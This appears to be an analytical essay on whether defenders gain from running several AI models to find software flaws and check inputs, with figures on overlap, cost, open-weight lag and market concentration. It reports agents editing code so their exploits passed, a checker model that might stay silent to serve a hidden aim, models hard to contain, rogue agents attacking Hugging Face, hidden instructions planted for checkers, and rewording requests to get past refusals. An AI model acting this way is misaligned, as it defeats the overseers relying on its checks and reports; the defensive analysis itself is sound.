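Some of the 121 issues may not be real flaws. The models rated 55 of them as high or critical, and Echo tried to exploit each of those. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports that 31 kept a high rating, 11 did less damage than the models had predicted, and the exploit failed for 13. Echo did not try to exploit the other 66, which had lower ratings. If those 66 include false alarms that only one model raised, the overlap between the models' genuine findings is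 higher than the table suggests.

The test depended on one of the three models, GLM-5.3, which wrote the exploits for all of them. Echo found GLM-5.3 the least reliable of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit, so some of the 13 failures may be real flaws that the model could not trigger. Echo also has an interest in the result, since it sells a service that runs several frontier models.

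Agreement between the models was not good evidence that a flaw was real. All three originally reported eight issues in common, but only one of the eight survived Echo's filtering. Similarly, all 25 runs in Snyk's study of Claude reported a harmless database function as dangerous.

### Would one model run three times do the same?

Echo ran each model only once on each project, so luck could explain much of the difference. If the three projects contained 300 equally obscure flaws and each run found a random 16 per cent of them, three runs would find, on average, 102 flaws once, 19 twice and one three times. This is almost exactly Echo's result, even though all three runs could use the same model. The figures of 300 and 16 per cent are chosen to fit that result, so they aren't evidence of how many flaws the projects contain. But the example shows that overlap can be low even when the models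 don't have different blind spots.

Snyk's study gives some idea of how much one model's findings vary from run to run. Tal and colleagues ran each of their five Claude configurations five times on ten small programs. Of the 158 Claude findings that Snyk Code had also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of Claude's 161 other findings, 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 appeared in only one.

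If a defender ran one configuration three times and pooled these less stable reports, the full counts imply that, on average, 55 per cent would come from only one run, 22 per cent from two and 23 per cent from all three. Echo's corresponding figures were 83, 17 and 1 per cent, so different models overlapped less than repeated runs of one model did.

Differences in program size could explain this. The largest program in Snyk's test had fewer than 400 lines of code, so Claude could read all of it every time. One of Echo's projects had more than 80,000 lines, according to *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026). A model has many more places to look in a project that size, so two runs are more likely to find different flaws.

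An experiment by Anthropic shows how little two searches of large projects by the same model can overlap. The company gave 45 copies of an agent the same instructions to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and chose where to search. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. The group found 266 flaws using Claude Mythos Preview. Agents that ran the same model independently, each on an assigned section of code, found 21 flaws, 12 of which the group had also found.

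About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code that the independent agents had to search, and the group used about four times as many tokens. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Both methods used the same model, and the difference between their lists therefore came largely from where and how long the agents searched. Even so, the group missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found.

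Repeated runs helped in other tests. Cloudflare found that one run of its early system caught only about half the bugs that several runs caught together. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed flaws. For most models, the three runs together found substantially more flaws than a single run.

Copies of one model can still be very alike in other ways. When Anthropic had 30 agents build a game together, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. The agents tended to converge when a task had an obvious first move. A large program, by contrast, has many reasonable places to start searching, and the agents in the flaw-hunting experiment could also specialise.

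### Same blind spots, different flaws

The low overlap in Echo's test need not contradict the exam results, in which models from different developers often made the same mistakes, because the two kinds of test measure different things. In an exam, every model answers every question, but in a code search, a model can miss a flaw either because it didn't recognise the problem in code it looked at or because it never looked at that code.

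Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and two models shown each piece of faulty code would both recognise the same 90 and miss the same ten. Now suppose that each model instead searches the program alone and gets through a random 30 per cent of it. Each finds 27 flaws, but only about eight of these are the same. Together they find 46 flaws, and 82 per cent of these are found by only one model, even though both models can recognise the same 90.

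Ten runs of either model would find about 87 of the 100 flaws. Neither model would find the last ten however many times it ran, and finding them would take a checker with different blind spots. A defender who buys a second model after running the first only once may therefore be paying for results that another run of the first would have produced.

A small test in Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* fits this explanation. When given individual functions, three frontier models all identified the faulty one and the nature of the bug. When given a whole file, Claude Opus and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 each succeeded where the other failed.

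One flaw in Echo's study shows both kinds of miss. It let a 512-byte input crash programs that used a popular JavaScript package, and only Mythos found it. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code. GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was looking for a different kind of attack. Another run might have led GLM-5.3 to that code, while GPT-5.6 Sol may have needed different instructions, such as those MDASH gives its specialised agents.

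There is also evidence of differences between models that reruns would probably not remove. In Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 failed in all three. If both models had the same chance of success on each run, a split this complete would happen at most one time in 32. However, this was only one of five cases; both models succeeded every time on two of the others, and neither fully succeeded on the remaining two.

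In the largest program Snyk tested, Claude Opus 4.6 had a more consistent weakness. In all five runs at its high setting, it missed every flaw of one common type, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Snyk Code, a conventional analyser, reported them all, although its findings also served as the answer key. More runs of the same model would probably not have helped.

A weaker model can also contribute. In the CyberGym study, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 searched 431 projects for unknown flaws. GPT-5 found 22 and GPT-4.1 found 7, including three that GPT-5 missed. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* reports that four models together covered many more types of flaw than any one alone, and that even a much smaller model was useful as a second opinion. Another run of the stronger model might have found some of the flaws that the weaker one added.

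### One run of each model, or two runs of one?

If a defender can afford two runs and doesn't know which of two models is better, there is a mathematical reason to use one run of each. Let a be the chance that a run of model A misses a particular flaw, and b the chance that a run of model B misses it. If runs are independent, two runs of A both miss it with probability a², two runs of B with probability b², and one run of each with probability ab. Because (a − b)² cannot be negative:

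ab ≤ (a² + b²)/2

This holds for every flaw, so it also holds for the total number missed. On average, running each model once misses no more flaws than picking one model at random and running it twice. If A misses a flaw 10 per cent of the time and B misses it 90 per cent, running each once misses it 9 per cent of the time. Running a randomly chosen model twice misses it 41 per cent of the time.

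The advantage disappears if the models are equally likely to find each flaw. A defender who knows that A is better on most of the flaws that matter may do better with two runs of A. Price also complicates the choice. In Echo's test, a run of Mythos cost about $303, roughly as much as ten runs of GPT-5.6 Sol at $30 each. A run of GLM-5.3 cost $22.

A defender can test whether a second model has different blind spots by running the first until new runs add almost nothing, then switching to the second. In large projects, reaching that point may take a long time. Anthropic's group of agents was still finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate after 27 million tokens.

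### Pooling, voting and patching

Academic tests of multi-model detection have had mixed results, largely because most combined verdicts by voting. A threshold as high as the seven votes out of ten in Zibaeirad's study would have discarded nearly all of Echo's findings, including the ones that worked.

Pooling the models' findings suits a search better because a flaw that only one model finds is as dangerous as one they all find. Pooling also produces more false alarms, so the system needs a good way to test what the models report. MDASH tries to trigger each reported flaw. Cloudflare requires a working test that runs against the original code, because its agents sometimes edited the code to make their exploits work.

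Such tests are less useful for some flaws. A program that lets one user read another's records may never crash, so someone has to decide whether the behaviour is wrong. Kim also says that language models still struggle with flaws that leak information through timing and other side effects, and with programs that break a formal specification. If every model struggles with these, a mixture of models will not help much.

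Several models could also propose patches, and the system could keep one that passes the tests. Voting on the patches would be awkward, since two correct ones may look quite different. A patch that stops an exploit can still break something else. Cloudflare's system runs a test that must fail before the patch and pass afterwards, blocks the patch if it finds that other features have stopped working, and leaves the final decision to a person.

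## What does it cost to defend with models weaker than the best?

Models from a second developer, older models and models that defenders can run on their own machines are often weaker than the best model available. How much this matters depends on whether the weaker model replaces the best one or works alongside it.

### Replacing the best model or adding to it

Suppose a strong checker misses 5 per cent of threats, weaker checkers each miss 30 per cent, and any one alarm stops an input.

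| Arrangement | Misses if the checkers are independent | Misses if their failures overlap as much as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Strong checker alone | 5% | 5% |
| Two weak checkers | 9% | 30% |
| Three weak checkers | 2.7% | 30% |
| Strong checker and one weak one | 1.5% | 5% |
| Strong checker on half the inputs, weak one on the rest | 17.5% | 17.5% |

Replacing the strong checker with two weak ones nearly doubles the misses, even if they are fully independent. Three independent weak checkers would beat the strong one, but their advantage shrinks quickly as their failures overlap more. If they behave as a single checker 40 per cent of the time, three of them miss 13.6 per cent of threats, and adding more cannot bring the miss rate below 12 per cent.

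Adding a weak checker to the strong one cannot increase misses under this rule. By the two-checker formula, their joint miss rate is 1.5 per cent at a correlation of zero and rises by about one percentage point for each 0.1 of correlation, reaching 3.5 per cent at 0.2. At 0.35 it reaches 5 per cent, because the weak checker then misses everything that the strong one misses. The weak checker also adds false alarms. If the strong checker raises them on 1 per cent of safe inputs and the weak one on 10 per cent, the pair raises them on about 11 per cent when their false alarms are independent.

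Dividing the inputs between two checkers, as in the last row of the table, is a form of replacement because only one checker sees each threat.

### What one generation is worth

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models attack simulated company networks. Its hardest network, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 successes for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

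AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

The test also measures attack, and its all-or-nothing result probably exaggerates how much worse an older model would be at defence. Breaking into a network takes a long chain of steps, which magnifies small differences in skill. A model with a 99 per cent chance of success at each step completes a 20-step chain 82 per cent of the time, while one with an 80 per cent chance completes it about 1 per cent of the time. Judging a single file is more like one step, so an older checker should fall behind by much less there. It should fall further behind when a flaw is spread over several files, because finding it is more like completing the whole chain.

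Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two generations in finer detail. In tests of finding unknown flaws in real systems, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14 per cent of easy challenges, 15 per cent of medium ones and 17 per cent of hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63, 30 and 39 per cent. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult class. Defenders look for the same kinds of flaw to fix them, so these figures are a better guide to how much less effective an older model would be for them.

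On the medium challenges, replacing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol would cut the success rate from 30 to 15 per cent. Using both would give 30 per cent if Sol solved only challenges that Astra also solved, and about 40 per cent if their successes were independent.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, about seven months behind at 14 points a year. But a second developer's model need not be weaker. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place that month.

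### Open-weight models and the defender's head start

A defender whose model is one generation behind is in most danger when attackers have the latest one. Developers of closed models try to prevent this by limiting access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Developers have no such control over open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

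In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones in general ability. They seem to be somewhat further behind in cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on GLM-5.3. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the lag had stayed roughly the same since then.

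The lag behind closed models was longer on longer tasks. In AISI's July tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on short exercises, but on a 32-step network attack it only matched one nearly seven months old. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the short exercises but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the network attack. A defender who tests a cheaper model only on short tasks may therefore underestimate how much it will miss in a large program.

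Defenders who use the best closed model have a head start of roughly half a year to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a model of similar skill. They lose that time if they scan only with the best open-weight model, but keep it if they use both. Open-weight models are already dangerous when attackers use them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which GLM-5.3 analyzed security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped, and built working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

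Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources for Axios's report that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources say that these models have been difficult to contain or control in internal tests, and that staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. If either company checked its strongest model with another developer's public one, the checker would probably be much weaker.

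### Could cheaper models have found what Mythos found?

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The security industry soon disagreed about whether cheaper models could find the same flaws. If they could, defenders would lose little by using them.

AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, tested cheaper models on some of the code in which Mythos had found flaws. According to *The jagged frontier of AI security*, all eight models spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One of them had only 3.6 billion parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens. In a separate test of 25 models for false alarms, small open models did better than most frontier models.

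But AISLE acknowledges that it gave the models the faulty function directly, often with hints about what to consider. Even so, only one of the eight models fully worked out a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD.

Semgrep made the models search more by giving five of them the whole file that contained each flaw and asking them to find the vulnerability. It ran this test eight times. The table shows how many of the eight runs named the faulty function at all.

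| Model | OpenBSD flaw | FreeBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 8 | 1 |

No model fully described either flaw in any run, and in 18 of the 21 runs where the model named the right function, its main finding was a different bug. The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the faulty function. Even then, Gemini missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs, and DeepSeek once described that flaw correctly but concluded that the code was safe.

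Semgrep takes the contrast between Opus and Qwen as evidence for using varied models. Together they would have named both faulty functions in most attempts, which neither could do alone. But a defender would also have had to investigate the wrong findings that the models ranked above the correct ones, and two flaws are too few to show that the pair would do well elsewhere. Semgrep also calls Qwen open-source, which is doubtful because Epoch AI lists this version as available only through an online service.

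AISLE argues in its defence that Mythos also works inside software that supplies context, and that a good harness can produce such hints for cheaper models. AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models in its own harness, but it did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD one. In Vidoc Security's test, Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, which suggests that Semgrep's simple request limited that model's performance.

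Critics reply that Anthropic itself gave Mythos little instruction beyond asking it to find a vulnerability in a program, then let it experiment. Reproducing a known flaw is also easier than discovering one, because the researchers know there is something to find and can keep adjusting the harness until the model finds it.

Results from real projects have been mixed. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 and attributed 271 of them to Mythos. In cURL, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found only one minor flaw, but other AI tools had already found a dozen or more.

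Both sides could be right about different parts of the work. Cheaper models often recognise a flaw once something else has narrowed the search, while Mythos needs less help to find it. A defender who relies on cheaper models must also pay to narrow the search and sort through the results. If a program has 10,000 safe functions and a cheap model wrongly flags 5 per cent of them, a person or another tool has to examine 500 false alarms. Semgrep found that the model did consistently better when a conventional program first picked out promising targets than when it was given the whole file.

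### A better checker or another one?

Some researchers who study how to monitor AI systems argue that, as long as defenders trust their models, they usually gain more from a stronger checker than from an ensemble. Varied training data is useful, but training one checker on all of it often works about as well as training several different models on it. In machine-learning competitions on Kaggle, ensembles bring modest gains and cost a lot to run, and the strength of the underlying model often matters more.

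*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found that the skill of the individual checkers predicted what panels caught, while their lineage did not. The panel of nine judges that did worse than its best member on several tasks fits this pattern.

In the earlier example, whether it is better to upgrade the strong checker or add the weak one depends on how correlated their misses are. At a correlation of 0.2, adding the weak checker cuts misses from 5 to 3.5 per cent. Upgrading to a strong checker that missed 3 per cent would cut them further and avoid the weak checker's false alarms. But if the two checkers' misses were independent, adding the weak one would cut misses to 1.5 per cent, and the upgrade would have to be much larger to match that.

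The argument for a single strong checker is weaker when the defender cannot trust that checker. A more capable checker can still deliberately stay silent about a problem, and it could be more dangerous if it has a hidden aim. Even researchers who doubt the value of ensembles of trusted models therefore see a use for monitors from other developers, if companies can solve the security and practical problems of using them.

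### Running costs and delay

A weaker model can be cheap enough that adding it barely raises the total cost. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, using the developers' advertised prices. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, so using both would cost 40 per cent more than using Opus alone. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so adding DeepSeek would raise the cost by about 2 per cent. These comparisons leave out the tasks on which the cheaper model failed.

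A cheap model can also make up for some of its weakness by running many times. If each independent run has a 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw, 22 runs have a 90 per cent chance. At $0.28 a run, 22 runs would cost about $6, roughly half the price of one run of Opus 4.5. Repetition will not help if the model has almost no chance of success on each run, which may have been true of GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's hardest network.

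For some work, the strongest model is too slow. O’Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a set of benchmarks, and took more than four minutes to produce its first output. Anthropic offers a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, but even that would be far too slow to check each request to a website before letting it through. The best model for a job that can wait, such as an overnight search of a company's code, may therefore be useless for checking live traffic.

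Many defenders therefore let a fast, cheap checker examine everything and send only what it flags to a stronger one. This saves money but loses most of the benefit of adding a checker, because the stronger checker never examines what the weaker one passes. With the earlier miss rates, the system would catch 66.5 per cent of threats (0.7 × 0.95) and miss 33.5 per cent, more than either checker would miss alone.

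Setting the first checker to flag inputs much more readily would remedy this. If it missed only 2 per cent of threats but flagged a fifth of all inputs, the whole system would miss about 7 per cent, and the strong checker would have four fifths less work.

### Integration and exposure

Each additional model needs its own connection, instructions, alarm threshold and tests. Someone must repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model, and find a substitute if the supplier withdraws it. Companies already struggle with the tools they have. Resilient Cyber's *The AI cyber capability curve* describes disconnected security products that sit unused and teams that never review most of their alarms.

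Extra alarms can cancel the benefit of an extra checker. In the earlier example, a strong checker alone catches 95 per cent of threats, and adding an independent weak one raises this to 98.5 per cent. If the added alarms mean that reviewers can read only a random 80 per cent of all alarms, the company acts on about 79 per cent of threats. Assuming reviewers could read every alarm before, the company acts on fewer threats with the weak checker than without it once they skip more than about 4 per cent of alarms.

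A defensive system can also become a target. *Rethinking cybersecurity when frontier AI enters the loop* notes that AI systems acting inside a company expand the boundary the company has to secure. A checker may need to read confidential code and hold passwords or access keys, and it also reads material from attackers, who can hide instructions in it. Using more suppliers increases the risk of a leak, because a thief needs to break into only one of them, even if a threat may have to get past every checker. If three suppliers each have an independent 1 per cent chance a year of a break-in that exposes their customers' code, the chance of at least one such break-in is about 3 per cent a year. Giving each checker only the access it needs, and no power to change code, limits the damage.

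An open-weight model avoids some of these problems because a company can run it on its own machines, without sending data to the developer, and keep using the same version indefinitely. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. In an emergency, a weaker model that is ready to use can be more useful than a stronger one that is unavailable or refuses to handle malicious code. But an attacker can download the same model and practise against it in private until an attack gets through, which is a good reason not to make it the only checker.

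## Will buyers settle on the single strongest model?

A company choosing one checker will usually pick the strongest it can afford. If many companies do the same, they end up with the same checker, which can leave them all worse off even though each made a sensible choice.

### A better tool that leaves everyone worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies this problem in hiring. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available.

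Suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. A firm's own evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and last 20 per cent. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 70 per cent of the time, second 15 per cent and last 15 per cent. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
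|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

A firm gains by switching to the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both switch, each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate falls from 44 to 42.5 per cent. Because they then share one ranking, both miss the outstanding candidate whenever the algorithm ranks that person last, which happens 15 per cent of the time. With separate evaluators, the second firm makes its own assessment, and both miss only 12 per cent of the time.

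Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under several standard models of ranking errors. The losses in their examples are small. In one, three firms each get a value of 0.551 with the shared algorithm and would get 0.552 without it. In another, the loss is about 4 per cent. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, everyone gains by sharing it.

Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, later proved that the damage is limited, with the best achievable total at most twice what firms get when each chooses for itself. The proof assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that rankings are more often right than wrong about any two candidates. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, partly because a firm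 can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared ranking overlooks.

### When the shared mistake is a security failure

Two companies with the same checker do not compete for the same candidate, so that source of loss disappears. However, both may fail at the same time, and part of the damage would fall on other people.

Suppose 100 banks each need a checker. The strongest model lets a serious attack through in one year in 100, and when it fails, it fails at every bank that uses it. Each weaker model fails in one year in 50, but each bank can choose a different one, and their failures are independent. Each bank halves its own risk by choosing the strongest model. If every bank does so, all 100 checkers fail together in one year in 100. With separate models, ten or more checkers would fail in the same year only about once in 30,000 years.

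The strongest model still causes fewer bank failures on average, one a year instead of two. In this example, it is the worse choice overall only if the additional harm a mass failure does to everyone else exceeds about 100 times what a failure costs one bank. A bank that counts only its own losses would ignore that harm. Real models are far from independent, so the example exaggerates what separate models could achieve, but it shows why the banks' interests and the public's can differ.

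The limit that Robert Kleinberg and his co-authors proved does not cover this case, because a breach has a negative value. Attackers also respond to what defenders buy. They gain more from getting past a checker that guards 100 banks than from getting past one that guards a single bank, so they will work harder to do it, and the shared model may fail more often as more banks adopt it.

Markets also reward diversity less in security than in hiring. A firm that looks elsewhere for staff keeps the good candidate it finds, whereas a bank with an unusual checker stays open when others fail, but much of the benefit goes to its customers and to the banks that trade with it. In a simpler example from *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (2017), a person who installs anti-malware software also protects everyone in their address book. However, *Multidefender Security Games*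 (2015) notes that strong protection can also push an attacker towards someone else, which can lead defenders whose risks are only weakly linked to spend too much.

The value of diversity doesn't justify buying bad checkers. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) found that the benefit of diversity depends largely on how secure the alternatives are. If each bank's separate model failed in one year in ten, ten or more banks would fail in more than half of all years.

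### Pressures towards one model

Benchmarks score models individually, so a buyer can see which model scores highest but not which second model would catch most of what the first one misses. Developers may also build similar models without meaning to. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (2023) suggests that better data representations can make competing models more alike and leave users worse off.

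Shared rankings can also stop buyers from learning which model is best. Hedden and Raghavan simulated people who repeatedly chose whichever of two options had done better so far. When everyone saw all the results, they identified the better option less often than when separate groups kept their own records. After an unlucky start, everyone could abandon the better option and never try it again. Similarly, if every buyer follows one leaderboard, a good model with a poor early result may get few further trials.

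Fear of blame also pushes buyers toward the strongest model. After a breach, a security manager who bought the top-ranked model can easily defend the choice, while one who bought the third-ranked model for variety will have to explain it. But this is a reason to include the strongest model, not to use it alone.

Volume discounts give buyers a reason to use only the strongest model. If a supplier takes 20 per cent off for a company that buys everything from it, splitting the same purchases between two suppliers at full price costs 25 per cent more.

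Staff also learn how one family of models behaves and write prompts and tests to suit it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) calls the result learning-based lock-in, because some of this knowledge is useless with another developer's model. According to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), such ties can make a customer dependent on one provider even when the market has several.

### Pressures towards several models

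Price is the most obvious reason to look beyond the leading model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to models from many developers. In mid-2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, but closed models handled about 80 per cent of the traffic. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers handled 23 per cent, although their total use was still growing. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so these figures probably overstate how readily other companies switch.

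Defenders also have reason to use more than one model because models sometimes refuse defensive work. When rogue AI agents attacked Hugging Face, its security team had 17,600 intrusion logs to examine. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that Claude Opus and Fable largely refused to analyse the attackers' commands and code, because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. The team therefore used GLM-5.2 instead.

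The security company ExtraHop had a similar experience when it asked AI agents to investigate attacks on a known Windows flaw. Many models refused when the request named the flaw. Most complied when the team described the same problem as a server making unexpected connections, but one major model refused every version. Different models refuse different requests, so a second model can often take over from the first.

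Security vendors are now building products that make such switches automatic. In July 2026, 15 of them formed the Agentic SOC Alliance (a SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches a company's systems for attacks). The alliance has proposed a design that keeps a company's security data and rules separate from the AI models, so the company can replace a model without rebuilding the rest.

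TechTarget also reports a test by Palo Alto Networks in which no model found more than 40 per cent of the flaws and the major models' findings overlapped surprisingly little. As with Echo's comparison, repeated runs of one model might have overlapped just as little.

Developers may also withhold their strongest cyber models. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* reports that UK banks had only restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos, which the government's AI adviser called a wake-up call. A bank that relies on one developer is exposed to that developer's outages and to its decisions about access and terms.

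### American companies and Chinese models

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It found that companies were adopting the models for their price, ease of customisation and near-frontier performance. Airbnb's chief executive had said that the company used Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". An earlier letter, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026), said that companies may also want alternatives to a small number of proprietary models.

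IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Qwen models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid the developers anything, so spending figures would leave out all of this use.

These models make the market more varied, but they may add less independence than their origins suggest. The committees say that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, so the Chinese models may share the American models' errors. Companies can also rename an open-weight model and build it into other products, so a buyer could install two security products without knowing that both are based on Qwen.

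Open-weight models can also lock buyers in. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months. The committees also note that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

The committees want the United States to develop its own open-weight models. They also want to bar Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. If the ban came before the new American models, the affected defenders would have fewer models to choose from. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* recognises the problem, arguing that cyber defenders should not have to choose between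 expensive or restricted American models and Chinese ones.

### How many developers do organisations use?

The best survey evidence comes from finance. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Cambridge with the Bank for International Settlements, the International Monetary Fund and others, found that 76 per cent of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57 per cent Google's, 35 per cent Anthropic's and 15 per cent DeepSeek's. The first two shares add up to 133 per cent, so at least 33 per cent of firms must use both OpenAI's and Google's models.

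Figures for business as a whole are less reliable. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) gives Anthropic 40 per cent of companies' spending on language models in 2025, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. The figures appear to come from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. In the same data, only 11 per cent of teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* concludes that companies add developers to those they already use and rarely replace one with another.

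Individuals do much the same. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 170 users of AI chat services used an average of 2.83 each, though the group was small and technically minded.

Concentration also varies by type of work. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) used OpenRouter's 2025 data to show that a few commercial developers dominated programming, translation, and legal and health-related tasks. Programming is the closest of these to searching code for flaws, so defenders may face a more concentrated market than the overall one.

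### Several suppliers, but one checker for each job

None of these figures measures how often two models check the same thing. A company that reviews code with one developer's model and filters email with another's would count as using two models in a survey, even though only one model checks each.

Suppose each of two models has a weakness that leaves its work undefended in one year in 100, and that the weaknesses are independent.

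| Arrangement | At least one job undefended | Both jobs undefended |
|---|---|---|
| One model does both jobs | 1% | 1% |
| A different model does each job | 2% | 0.01% |
| Both models check both jobs | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Giving each job a different model makes it much less likely that all the jobs fail at once, but it nearly doubles the chance that at least one fails. Only the last arrangement provides redundancy within each job, and it requires twice as many checks.

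A second model kept on standby helps when the first is unavailable or refuses a request, as at Hugging Face. But if the first model wrongly judges a malicious file safe, the system won't call the second. Most of the multi-model products that TechTarget describes use this standby design, so their spread is better evidence of protection against refusals and outages than against shared misses.

Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that everyone might share one system built from several models. In their hiring simulations, firms that all used the average of several independent estimates chose better candidates than firms that each used one estimate. Companies that all rented the same multi-model security service could benefit in the same way, for less money than building their own. But the service's software would be a common point of failure, as the Falcon sensor was in the CrowdStrike outage.

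### What financial regulators have said

Financial regulators have paid particular attention to shared suppliers because trouble at one bank can spread to others. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), based on research for the European Central Bank (ECB), examines how banks and asset managers depend on a few providers of AI models and cloud computing. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the research found that institutions can face the same risks even when they use AI for different tasks. A fault in one model could harm both a bank that uses it to detect fraud and a fund that uses it to choose investments.

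Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, has described another danger, which is that firms with similar models could react to events in the same way. Nearly nine in ten significant euro-area banks already use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* that Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international watchdog, has told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

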